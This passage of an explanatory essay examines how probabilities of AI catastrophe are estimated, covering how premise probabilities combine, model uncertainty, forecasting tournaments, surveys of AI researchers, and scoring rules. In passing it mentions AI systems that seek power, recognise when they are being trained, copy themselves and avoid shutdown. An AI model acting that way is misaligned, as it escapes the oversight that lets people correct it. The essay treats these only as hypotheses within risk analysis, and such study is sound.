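The median chance is 0.81%, but the mean is 6.25%. About two-thirds of the mean comes from the row with four lax guards. A single strict guard makes the trip very risky, so most combinations are bad for the smuggler even though the average guard lets half of all smugglers through. Likewise, one low probability anywhere in the chain of steps towards an AI catastrophe makes the whole product low.

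For a single trip, the smuggler should use the mean. Out of 10,000 smugglers in this position, 625 would get through, not 81. Someone who wants a single probability of an AI catastrophe should also use the mean. If we draw the survey answers for each step independently, the average of all the products is still 18.7%, whatever the shape of the distribution. The essay's 1.6% describes a typical combination of answers, so it isn't directly comparable to Carlsmith's 5% or the 15% that the contest's organisers had suggested.

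The spread is useful for a different decision, whether to find out more before acting. If the smuggler learns that the first guard is lax, the chance of success rises from 6.25% to 11.25%, and if the guard is strict, it falls to 1.25%. The essay similarly recommends spending less effort on estimating the overall probability and more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, for example by studying whether people could stop an AI that already had substantial resources.

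The median also depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. Suppose one agency trains all four guards, so that either all are lax or all are strict. The smuggler then has a 50% chance of facing four lax guards, and the mean rises to 33%. Steps towards an AI catastrophe may be linked in the same way. If alignment is very hard, more systems will probably seek power, and those systems will probably be harder to correct. Drawing each step's probability separately would also combine one respondent's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about what follows, producing views that nobody in the survey held.

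The essay concedes that the result holds only under quite specific assumptions about how the steps fit together. It also does not treat 1.6% as negligible. If a doctor told someone that donating bone marrow to a stranger carried a 1.6% risk of death, that person would have to think very hard about donating.

### When the model itself may be wrong

Putting a range on every premise doesn't help if the list of premises is a bad description of the danger. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a calculated risk is the risk given that the argument behind it is sound. To get the overall risk, we also need the risk if the argument is flawed, and we weight the two as we weighted the risks with and without advanced AI.

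Suppose a model puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a million, but we think there is a 5% chance the model is wrong, and that the risk would be 1% in that case. The total risk is 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.05%. This is about 500 times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from our guess about what happens if the model is wrong. Making the model ten times more precise would barely change the total.

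A 5% chance of a serious flaw isn't too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues collected error rates from fields where people try hard to get things right. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, and a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in roughly 11% of the statistical results. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. These are only errors of calculation. An argument can also start from the wrong theory, or apply a good theory to the wrong model of the world.

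This matters most for extreme figures. LeCun puts the risk from AI below 0.01%. If the risk is 1% when his reasoning is wrong, he has to be at least 99% sure that it is right. Very high estimates have the same problem. Suppose doom is certain if Yudkowsky's arguments are sound, and the risk is 20% if they aren't. To stay above 95%, he has to put the chance that they are unsound below 1 in 16.

For a moderate estimate, the correction is smaller and can raise or lower it. Assuming a 20% chance that Carlsmith's whole approach is misconceived, his 5% estimate falls to about 4% if the risk in that case is zero, and rises to about 8% if the risk is 20%.

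Someone could abuse this reasoning to claim that we may never assign a very low probability to a risk we poorly understand. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objects to that step in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014). He imagines a charity that claims a donation will save 10⁵⁰ future lives. A donor too unsure to assign the claim a probability below one in a million would calculate an expected 10⁴⁴ lives saved, so the donor's uncertainty would become an overwhelming reason to give.

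Karnofsky proposes giving a shaky calculation less weight relative to whatever else we know. In the simplest version, we weight each estimate by one over the square of its uncertainty. Say an investor calculates that a deal is worth $50, give or take $40, but her poor record suggests that her deals are worth about $10, give or take $10. The combined estimate is about $12. If her calculation were accurate to within $5, the combined estimate would be $42. Karnofsky intends this method for judging how good an action is, and he doesn't recommend using it to adjust a probability such as P(doom). A legislator could still borrow the idea by giving Carlsmith's 5% less influence over a decision than a 5% from a well-tested flood model.

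A second argument also helps if it could be right even if the first were wrong. Physicists had two such arguments about the collider in New York, since the record of cosmic-ray collisions didn't depend on their theory of what the machine would produce. Carlsmith's three-premise version is a much weaker check on his six-premise one, because he supplied both sets of numbers and tried to make them agree.

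### Where the inputs come from

Carlsmith says his main hope is to set out the arguments so that people can debate them productively, not to push for a particular number. He succeeded, since Soares could say which steps he thought had been given too low a probability, and the superforecasters' answers showed that they doubted the last three steps. Critics have nothing comparable to examine in Hubinger's "more than 10%".

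Splitting a claim into premises doesn't produce evidence for them. Sherlock Holmes could trust his two in three chance of catching the burglar because he knew how many plaster busts there were. Carlsmith's multiplication is just as sound, but his 40% for the fifth premise is a judgement with no comparable evidence behind it. His chain of six judgements doesn't meet the standard of Narayanan and Kapoor, who would accept a number from a model that a sceptic also trusts.

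Researchers can investigate some of the premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reworks Carlsmith's argument into claims such as "some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use" and "some misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals". Researchers can look for early signs of both in existing models, and readers can adjust the probability of the relevant step when the results come in. Researchers can't test by experiment the premise that humanity would fail to regain control after a trillion dollars of damage, which Carlsmith put at 40% and the superforecasters at 5%.

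## What surveys and forecasting tournaments have found

Asking more people can't settle that premise either, but it can show how typical Carlsmith and those superforecasters are, and whether informed people agree after discussing the subject for months. The Forecasting Research Institute made the most thorough attempt, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and existential risk in general.

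### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Participants forecast in four stages. They first worked alone, then discussed the questions in a team of fellow experts or fellow superforecasters. Expert teams then merged with superforecaster teams, and finally each merged team read another's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and the institute offered prizes for written arguments that helped others forecast better.

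The tournament was also meant to pay people for accuracy, which is hard when nobody will know the answer until 2100. For questions about dates after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will say, and the most accurate predictions win. The hope is that people trying to predict others' careful judgement will work out what the evidence supports. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. Forecasters scored this way were as accurate as those scored by a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score when they report their true credence. Both groups were more accurate than a control group.

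Reciprocal scoring can't penalise a mistake that everyone makes. In the XPT, the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts also gave lower estimates of every catastrophe. This may not be a reason to prefer low estimates, because the superforecasters scored higher than the experts only by being better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small social group who have spent years discussing forecasts together, so they may have already known one another's opinions.

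The main AI question was whether AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the population below 5,000, by 2100. The median AI expert said 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 0.25% or less and another quarter said 12% or more, while three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. This outcome is narrower than P(doom) because it excludes futures in which AI systems take control and most people survive. The superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

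Months of argument changed little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. In the comments, several participants blamed the format. One described his team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and said that feedback on his notes often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten what he was thinking.

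Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest the less flattering explanation that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of being embarrassed by the outcome. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. This counts against the high estimates more than the low ones, although a superforecaster who says 0.01% for 2100 is just as safe from embarrassment.

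The forecasts for different dangers were highly correlated, so people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Some of this correlation may come from temperament, but it could also come from a reasonable belief that bears on all three, such as that governments handle emergencies badly.

Part of the gap between the groups came from their views on whether advanced AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that somebody builds AGI (roughly, cheap AI that can fully replace human labour) by 2070. The table shows medians for only those who replied, so its first row differs slightly from the main results.

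| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The last two questions asked about extinction from any cause, so they aren't perfectly comparable with the first. But most of the ninefold disagreement disappears when both groups assume AGI arrives and allow another century for extinction to happen. The superforecasters thought AGI by 2070 was only 13% likely, so for someone who is sure it will arrive before then, the 1% or the 3% is more relevant than the 0.38% usually quoted.

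### The follow-up on the disagreement

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned participants, all experts, gave a median probability of 20% to an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

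The participants' main task was to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether an independent testing group would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two sides by about one percentage point out of 20, so they expected to disagree almost as much in 2030 as they did in 2023.

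The sceptics and the concerned group were much closer on a longer and broader question. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. So a sceptic who gives 0.12% for this century doesn't necessarily think AI is safe.

The two sides disagreed about what to expect by default. The sceptics thought that drastic change is usually slow and that people adapt to it, so they wanted very strong evidence before predicting a catastrophe this century. The concerned group thought that creating something more capable than humans was dangerous enough to shift the burden of proof. This is the reference class problem again, and the participants couldn't solve it in two months of discussion. The institute found little sign that the two sides had misunderstood each other or expected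 very different things in the next few years.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The XPT had only a few dozen AI experts. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed far more people, though much more briefly, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its central question on risk is how likely future progress in AI is to lead to human extinction or an equally lasting and serious loss of human power. That is close to the usual meaning of P(doom), though the question has no deadline.

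AI Impacts ran the latest round of its survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in one of six leading AI conferences or journals in 2023. They received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing those from people invited by mistake.

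The median answer to the central question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined this question with two variants, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. The median had doubled from 5% in 2023, but the mean had risen only about two points, from 16.2%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a modest share of them change their minds.

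The researchers also brought forward their forecasts for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2022 they gave this a 50% chance by 2059. In 2023 the date was 2047, and in the latest round it was 2042. AI Impacts collected the latest answers nearly two years before publishing them, so the survey doesn't show what researchers thought after the events of summer 2026.

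The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports newer forecasts, made in May and June by the panel of AI experts that Narayanan advises. The panel estimated the chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progress is slow to 2030, and at 10% if progress is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at both mental and physical tasks by then. The panel also attributed to AI about two-thirds of the total risk of a catastrophe on that scale in the rapid scenario, and about 30% in the slow one.

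Superforecasters gave higher odds than experts for a smaller disaster, reversing the usual pattern. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. The superforecasters who rated Carlsmith's premises had likewise thought serious damage much more likely than humanity permanently losing power. Superforecasters evidently expect AI to do a lot of harm but expect people to recover from it.

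### How the question changes the answer

Surprising evidence against the precision of these numbers comes from people who are neither experts nor superforecasters. Alongside the XPT, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 2%. That falls between the estimates of the superforecasters and the AI experts, so the public appeared to roughly agree with the specialists.

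The institute then asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X", after showing them ten examples of other probabilities. The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median for AI extinction fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

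Anchoring probably explains much of this. People who know little about a probability tend to stay near whatever numbers are in front of them. A percentage box suggests numbers from 1 to 99, so someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely writes a small one, such as 2. After seeing the lightning example, the same person looks for a number that sounds very unlikely beside it. The institute changed the format and added examples at the same time, so the survey doesn't show how much of the drop came from each. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested testing the two changes separately, for example by giving the odds version with examples no rarer than 1 in 100.

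The fossil record of mammals suggests about a 1 in 7,000 chance that a typical species dies out in a period as long as the rest of this century, before adding any danger from nuclear weapons or AI. The public's lower answer, 1 in 15 million, is about 2,000 times smaller than that, so it is not necessarily closer to the truth. It also doesn't necessarily show what people really believe, because most of those surveyed probably had no stable number to report in either format.

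It is unclear how much this affects specialists. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a much smaller effect on experts, who had mostly thought about the subject before, and on superforecasters, who are used to small probabilities. That seems likely, but a commenter replied that an effect that changes the public's answer by a factor of nearly a million could be a thousand times smaller for experts and still matter a great deal for an estimate of 3%.

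We do know that AI researchers' answers depend on the wording. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, gave different people different versions of the extinction question:

| Probability of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment from | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
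| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than the broader outcome in the first row. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so the inconsistency is between groups. Naming a specific way for things to go wrong probably made a catastrophe easier to imagine. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance.

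That twofold difference is tiny compared with the effect on the public. Wording matters more for dates. In the latest round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2042, but a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated only by 2098. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain.

How a survey defines a catastrophe can affect its results as much as how it words its questions. In a Delphi study, panel members answer questions, see a summary of one another's answers and then answer again. The forum post *New paper* summarises one with 272 AI experts, who gave at least 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people *or* cost more than $100 billion, and Hurricane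 Katrina cost more than that. The result is therefore not comparable with the XPT's 3%, which is an estimate for human extinction.

### Who answers

Only about one in ten invited researchers answered the latest AI Impacts survey, and critics reasonably ask whether worried researchers were more likely to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the 2023 round because so many questions were written from the perspective of people who fear doom. If others like him refused for the same reason, the survey's risk estimates are too high.

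Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method because they misunderstand it. In the 2023 paper, Grace and colleagues report that response rates were similar across most of the groups of researchers they compared. This eases concern about differences they could observe, such as seniority or location, but they couldn't observe how worried the non-respondents were.

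In the latest round, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as the others, the true share among everyone invited would be about 34%. If they were half as likely, it would be about 68%. For the true share to be only 5%, they would have to be about 20 times as likely to reply. Selection bias could therefore easily make the survey wrong by a third or so, but it probably couldn't produce this result if only a small fringe held the view.

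Selection can also make estimates too low. People who think a technology is likely to end in disaster have a reason not to work on it, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. That optimism could raise or lower their estimates, since a researcher who expects rapid progress might fear the results more. AI Impacts also says that its sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues where it finds names. It isn't obvious how those people would have answered, since they see the newest systems first but are also paid to build them.

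The XPT experts had selected themselves much more strongly. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and it has long considered AI one of the greatest dangers. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement added that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. He suspected that experts who spend months debating existential risks with strangers are unusually open to unorthodox ideas. That would raise the experts' estimates. The superforecasters' estimates might instead be too low, since they earned their reputations on questions where the safest bet is often that little will change.

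Survey results can depend heavily on who chooses to take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a version of the AI Impacts question before it began. Their median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among researchers in 2023. The paper attributes much of the difference to the sort of person who attends such events, though its survey also changed the wording and offered bands instead of a blank space. Selection also affects the video interviews with AI company staff that Palisade Research released in autumn 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and that safety teams are overrepresented.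 Palisade openly acknowledges all of this. The interviews are good evidence that some insiders are very worried, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

### What a hundredfold disagreement proves

Critics often treat the disagreement between estimates as proof that the numbers are made up. Public figures' estimates differ partly because they refer to different outcomes and deadlines, but that can't explain the disagreement in the XPT, where everyone answered the same question with the same deadline and many had discussed it for months.

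The spread is easiest to see on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the probability by ten. On an ordinary scale from 0% to 100%, answers of 0.25% and 0.0025% look identical, though one is a hundred times the other. The middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48, or nearly two steps on the logarithmic scale. The median expert's answer was only eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%, which falls within that range. It is misleading to describe the result as experts against superforecasters, because the experts disagreed more with one another.

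If perfect reasoning from the available evidence would lead everyone to the same value, many of these people are far from it. Suppose that value is 1.7%, midway between 0.25% and 12% on a logarithmic scale. Then the lowest quarter of the AI experts are too low by a factor of about seven or more, and the highest quarter are too high by as much. Any other value would make one of those quarters even more wrong. So being an AI expert doesn't make somebody's estimate reliable.

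Disagreement among the experts doesn't show that none of them knows anything, although critics usually want to go that far. If five people value an old violin at $200, $500, $3,000, $8,000 and $20,000, most of them must be badly wrong, but one may be a dealer who has sold three like it. To show that the dealer is guessing too, we would have to ask how she reached her figure. The same is true of an AI expert, although there are no past AI catastrophes on which to base an estimate.

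The strongest version of the critics' argument is that readers can't tell which forecasters to trust. Track records on other questions don't solve this, because experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 XPT questions that had been resolved when the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

The disagreement also doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low. The hundredfold spread is as much a reason to doubt a low estimate as a high one, though people usually mention it to dismiss high ones. If the range of expert opinion makes Hubinger's "more than 10%" worthless, it also makes LeCun's "below 0.01%" worthless. The spread therefore doesn't support the conclusion that the risk is negligible.

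### Whether averaging helps

One way to handle disagreement is to average everyone's answers, since some will be too high and others too low, but the result depends on the type of average. For five forecasters who say 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 80%, the median is 5% and the mean is 21%. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together, is 3.8%. The 80% answer accounts for most of the mean, while the geometric mean gives more influence to very low answers.

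*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that about 4% of XPT participants, nearly all of them superforecasters, put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero. A single zero makes the group's geometric mean zero, however high the other answers are, so anyone who uses that method has to leave the zeros out or replace them. Zero is also an odd answer from a trained forecaster, because under the standard rule for updating credences, no evidence could ever raise it.

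The AI Impacts survey found a median of 10% and a mean of 18%, and either can be appropriate to use. The median describes a typical researcher's view. The mean is better for someone who considers every researcher equally likely to be right and wants one overall probability, for the same reason that the smuggler should use the mean.

A more serious difficulty is that averaging cancels only the errors that people make independently. Imagine hikers estimating the distance to a village. Each makes a personal error of about 2 km, and all of them rely on an old map that is wrong by 1 km. If b is the error they share, s the typical size of their personal errors and n the number of hikers, the expected squared error of their average is:

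b² + s²/n

A single hiker will typically be off by about 2.2 km. The average of 100 hikers will be off by about 1.02 km, and the average of 10,000 will still be off by almost exactly 1 km, because adding hikers doesn't correct the error in the map.

People who estimate P(doom) may have been swayed by the same influences. The XPT's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, and four of them were 5%. Many of the experts belonged to one movement and had presumably read the same books. Many of the superforecasters also shared a view, since they suspected that the AI progress of 2022 was the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. If they were wrong, averaging 80 of their forecasts would have preserved the error. The forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* concludes that none of the combined forecasts of existential risk looks reliable,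 although its writer normally believes whatever the forecasting sites say.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question five times each. The models typically answered about 10%, the same as the median AI researcher in the latest survey. Giving them more time to reason barely changed their estimates, though it widened their uncertainty, mostly towards higher risk. But developers train these models on human writing that includes many articles about P(doom) and probably the earlier surveys, so their answers are much closer to one opinion repeated than to 241 separate ones. Their agreement with the researchers is therefore very weak evidence that either group is right.

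## Whether a forecasting record can support an estimate of doom

A forecaster with no data or model can still point to how their earlier forecasts turned out. The nurse's record gave the hospital good reason to trust her hunches, although she couldn't explain them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this kind of support for geopolitical forecasts but reject it for P(doom). They point out that we wouldn't believe someone with an excellent record on elections who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. They also argue that even an enormously long record couldn't reveal a habit of exaggerating tiny risks.

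### Scoring a forecast

Suppose Anna gives an 80% chance that a ferry strike will end by Friday, and Ben gives 60%. The most common way to grade them is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the forecaster's probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The main alternative is the logarithmic score, −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Under both rules, a lower score is better.

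| | Anna (80%) | Ben (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if the strike ends | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Brier score if it doesn't | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Log score if the strike ends | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Log score if it doesn't | 1.61 | 0.92 |

Both are proper scoring rules, so Anna can't expect to gain by exaggerating. If she believes 80% and says so, her expected Brier score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she says 100% instead, her expected score is 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, which is worse.

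The Brier score rewards forecasters both for calibration and for distinguishing the cases where an event happens from those where it doesn't. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but never helps anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

Forecasts of rare disasters barely affect either score unless the disasters happen. Suppose Ben gives a 1% chance to a disaster whose true probability is one in a million, and it doesn't happen. He has exaggerated the risk by a factor of 10,000, but this adds only 0.0001 to his Brier score. If he had given a 65% chance instead of 60% that the strike would end, and it did, he would have lowered his score by 0.0375, enough to offset 375 such exaggerations. Under the log score, the same improvement offsets only about eight. Under either score, someone can have an excellent record on strikes and elections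 while being wildly wrong about rare disasters.

Underestimating a risk has a much larger effect on the log score if the event happens. A forecaster who gave it one in a million gets a log score of 13.8, compared with 4.6 for one who said 1%. The score for saying 0% is infinite, so that forecaster's average stays infinite however good their later forecasts are. The Brier score penalizes such errors much less because it never exceeds 1. The Brier scores of the 1% and one-in-a-million forecasters would differ by only about 0.02.

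Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this asymmetry gives an unsure forecaster a reason to report the high end of their range. In a footnote, they say more exactly that the forecaster should report the mean. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% gets the best expected score under either rule by reporting 5.05%. That is about half the higher figure and 50 times the lower one, but it isn't an exaggeration. The smuggler facing four checkpoints had to use the mean for the same reason.

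### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how hard exaggeration is to detect. Two forecasters, F and G, each answer a long list of questions. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one in a million chance. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many questions each would have to answer before F had a 95% chance of the better average score.

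They estimate about a hundred million under the log score and a trillion under the Brier score. Their reasoning has three steps, where ε is G's lowest possible forecast, here 0.01:

1. Only a fraction ε of the questions have a true probability below ε, so G makes a mistake on just one question in 100.
2. G's expected loss on those questions is tiny, roughly in proportion to ε under the log score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all the questions, it shrinks to about ε² and ε³.
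3. Luck affects every question. Even someone who knows that an event has a 50% chance can't know whether it will happen. To see such a small loss through all that luck, we need a number of questions proportional to 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

With ε = 0.01, those are 100 million and 1 trillion. Including the constants these estimates leave out raises them to about 2 billion and 2 trillion, which strengthens the argument.

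But the numbers are this large because F and G answer different questions, and one may get harder questions than the other. If they answer the same questions, they give identical answers to 99% of them and score the same on those whatever happens, so luck on those questions cancels out.

We can then ignore everything except the questions with a true probability below 1%. If p is the true probability, G's expected loss on one question under the Brier score is (ε − p)², which averages ε²/3 when p is spread evenly between 0 and ε. Under the log score, the average is about ε/4. The difference between the two forecasters' scores also varies from question to question, with a standard deviation of about √(ε³/3) under the Brier score and √(ε/4) under the log score. If we treat the average of many such differences as following a normal distribution (the bell curve), F has a 95% chance of being ahead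 after n questions, where

n = (1.645 × standard deviation ÷ average loss)²

| | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| G's average loss per question | 0.0025 | 0.000033 |
| Standard deviation of the difference | 0.05 | 0.00058 |
| Questions needed | about 1,100 | about 800 |

So roughly a thousand questions about rare events are enough under either rule. The normal distribution is only a rough approximation here, because about five of the thousand events would happen, but it isn't wrong by a factor of a million. If the questions still covered the whole range from 0 to 1, F and G would have to answer about 100,000 to get a thousand about rare events. The question writers can avoid this by asking only about rare events.

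An even simpler test compares two forecasters. One gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, and the other gives each a one-in-a-million chance. The first forecaster's estimates imply a chance of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, that none of the events happens, while the second's imply a chance of 99.97%. If none happens, the result therefore favours the second forecaster by about 20 to 1. If exactly one happens, it favours the first by about 500 to 1.

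Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they conclude that a systematic habit of exaggerating tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable", since 300 well-chosen questions could expose it in this example. Most arguments about P(doom) also concern probabilities much larger than one in a million. If 29 independent events all fail to happen, that is enough to favour a forecaster who gave each a 0.1% chance over one who gave each 10%, by the same 20 to 1.

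Very small probabilities remain hard to tell apart. Separating 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million to the same standard would take about 30,000 events. We could therefore use a forecasting record to judge whether someone who gives 10% tends to be alarmist, but probably not whether LeCun's "below 0.01%" should be a hundred times lower.

The more lasting obstacle is finding enough independent questions that resemble an AI catastrophe. Ten questions about whether a new flu strain will reach ten neighbouring countries are closer to one question than to ten, because the outcomes are linked. A forecaster could collect 300 independent questions by asking about dam failures, coups and bank collapses. The results would show whether they generally exaggerate rare dangers, which is worth knowing about anyone who quotes a P(doom). But someone who forecasts these events well may still know nothing about whether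 people could regain control of a superintelligent machine.

### What precise forecasts are worth

In geopolitics, where forecasters do have long records, the evidence supports precise numbers better than many sceptics expect. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people from the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that identified the first superforecasters. Between 2011 and 2015, volunteers answered 380 questions set by a US intelligence research agency, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

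The researchers made the forecasts vaguer and measured how much less accurate they became. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into equal categories and moved each forecast to the middle of its category. With seven categories, similar to the standard phrases that US intelligence analysts use, a forecast of 3% becomes about 7%. With three, similar to "low", "medium" and "high" confidence, it becomes 17%. With two, it becomes 25%, which means little more than "probably not". The table shows the average increase in the Brier score, so a higher number means a bigger loss of accuracy.

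| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15% |
| Everyone | 1.9% | 12% | 31% |
| Superforecasters | 40% | 236% | 562% |

The superforecasters' losses look large partly because their original scores were so good that a small absolute change is a large percentage. A few questions also raise the average losses. On the median question, rounding their forecasts to seven categories made their scores 10% worse, and rounding to two made them 142% worse. Even so, the digits that critics call false precision contained information about what would happen.

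After Friedman and colleagues controlled for overall accuracy, neither education nor numeracy predicted how finely a person could usefully divide the probability scale. An hour's training in probability helped, as did working in a group. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 categories, each roughly nine percentage points wide. This suggests that a good forecaster can meaningfully distinguish 10% from 30%, but it doesn't justify the half percentage point in a forecast of 30.5%.

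The results for extreme forecasts are less encouraging. Rounding superforecasters' forecasts in the lowest of the seven categories made their Brier scores 86% worse on average. But for all forecasters together, the same rounding slightly improved the score on the median question and improved the median log score by 7.5%. Ordinary forecasters were evidently too confident when they gave numbers close to zero. The same pattern appeared at the top of the scale, so there is reason for caution about either a tiny or a very high P(doom) from somebody without a record.

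The study provides little more evidence about tail risks. To avoid infinite log scores, Friedman and colleagues replaced every 0% forecast with 1% and every 100% forecast with 99%, which affected 19% of the data. People made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and Hubinger's ten-year horizon is about 48 times as long.

### Forecasts over decades

There is much less evidence about forecasts that span decades, because researchers have to collect them and then wait decades to grade them. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, grades forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. He asked a few dozen specialists and well-educated generalists which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change.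 The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

The nuclear specialists forecast more accurately than the others, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057. They also beat a formula given the actual rate at which countries went nuclear. Nearly all of their advantage came from telling risky countries from safe ones, not from simply raising the alarm more often. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, while the others were wrong 45% of the time. This case doesn't support the suspicion that specialists exaggerate dangers in their own field.

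Border specialists had no such advantage. Their average score was 0.097, slightly worse than the non-specialists' 0.092, though the difference could easily be chance. Everyone's accuracy fell about 2.5 times faster with time on borders than on nuclear weapons. So some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee that ability. We don't know whether AI catastrophe is more like nuclear proliferation, where the specialists understood something lasting about the causes, or more like border disputes.

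Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. They chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters "a sporting chance", and only four participants in 1988 and eleven in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists. Participants judged about one country a minute, which may have hidden some of their skill. They also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and round anything closer to 0% than to 10% down to zero. As a result, 65% of answers were zero, and nobody can use them to study the difference between 1% and one in a million.

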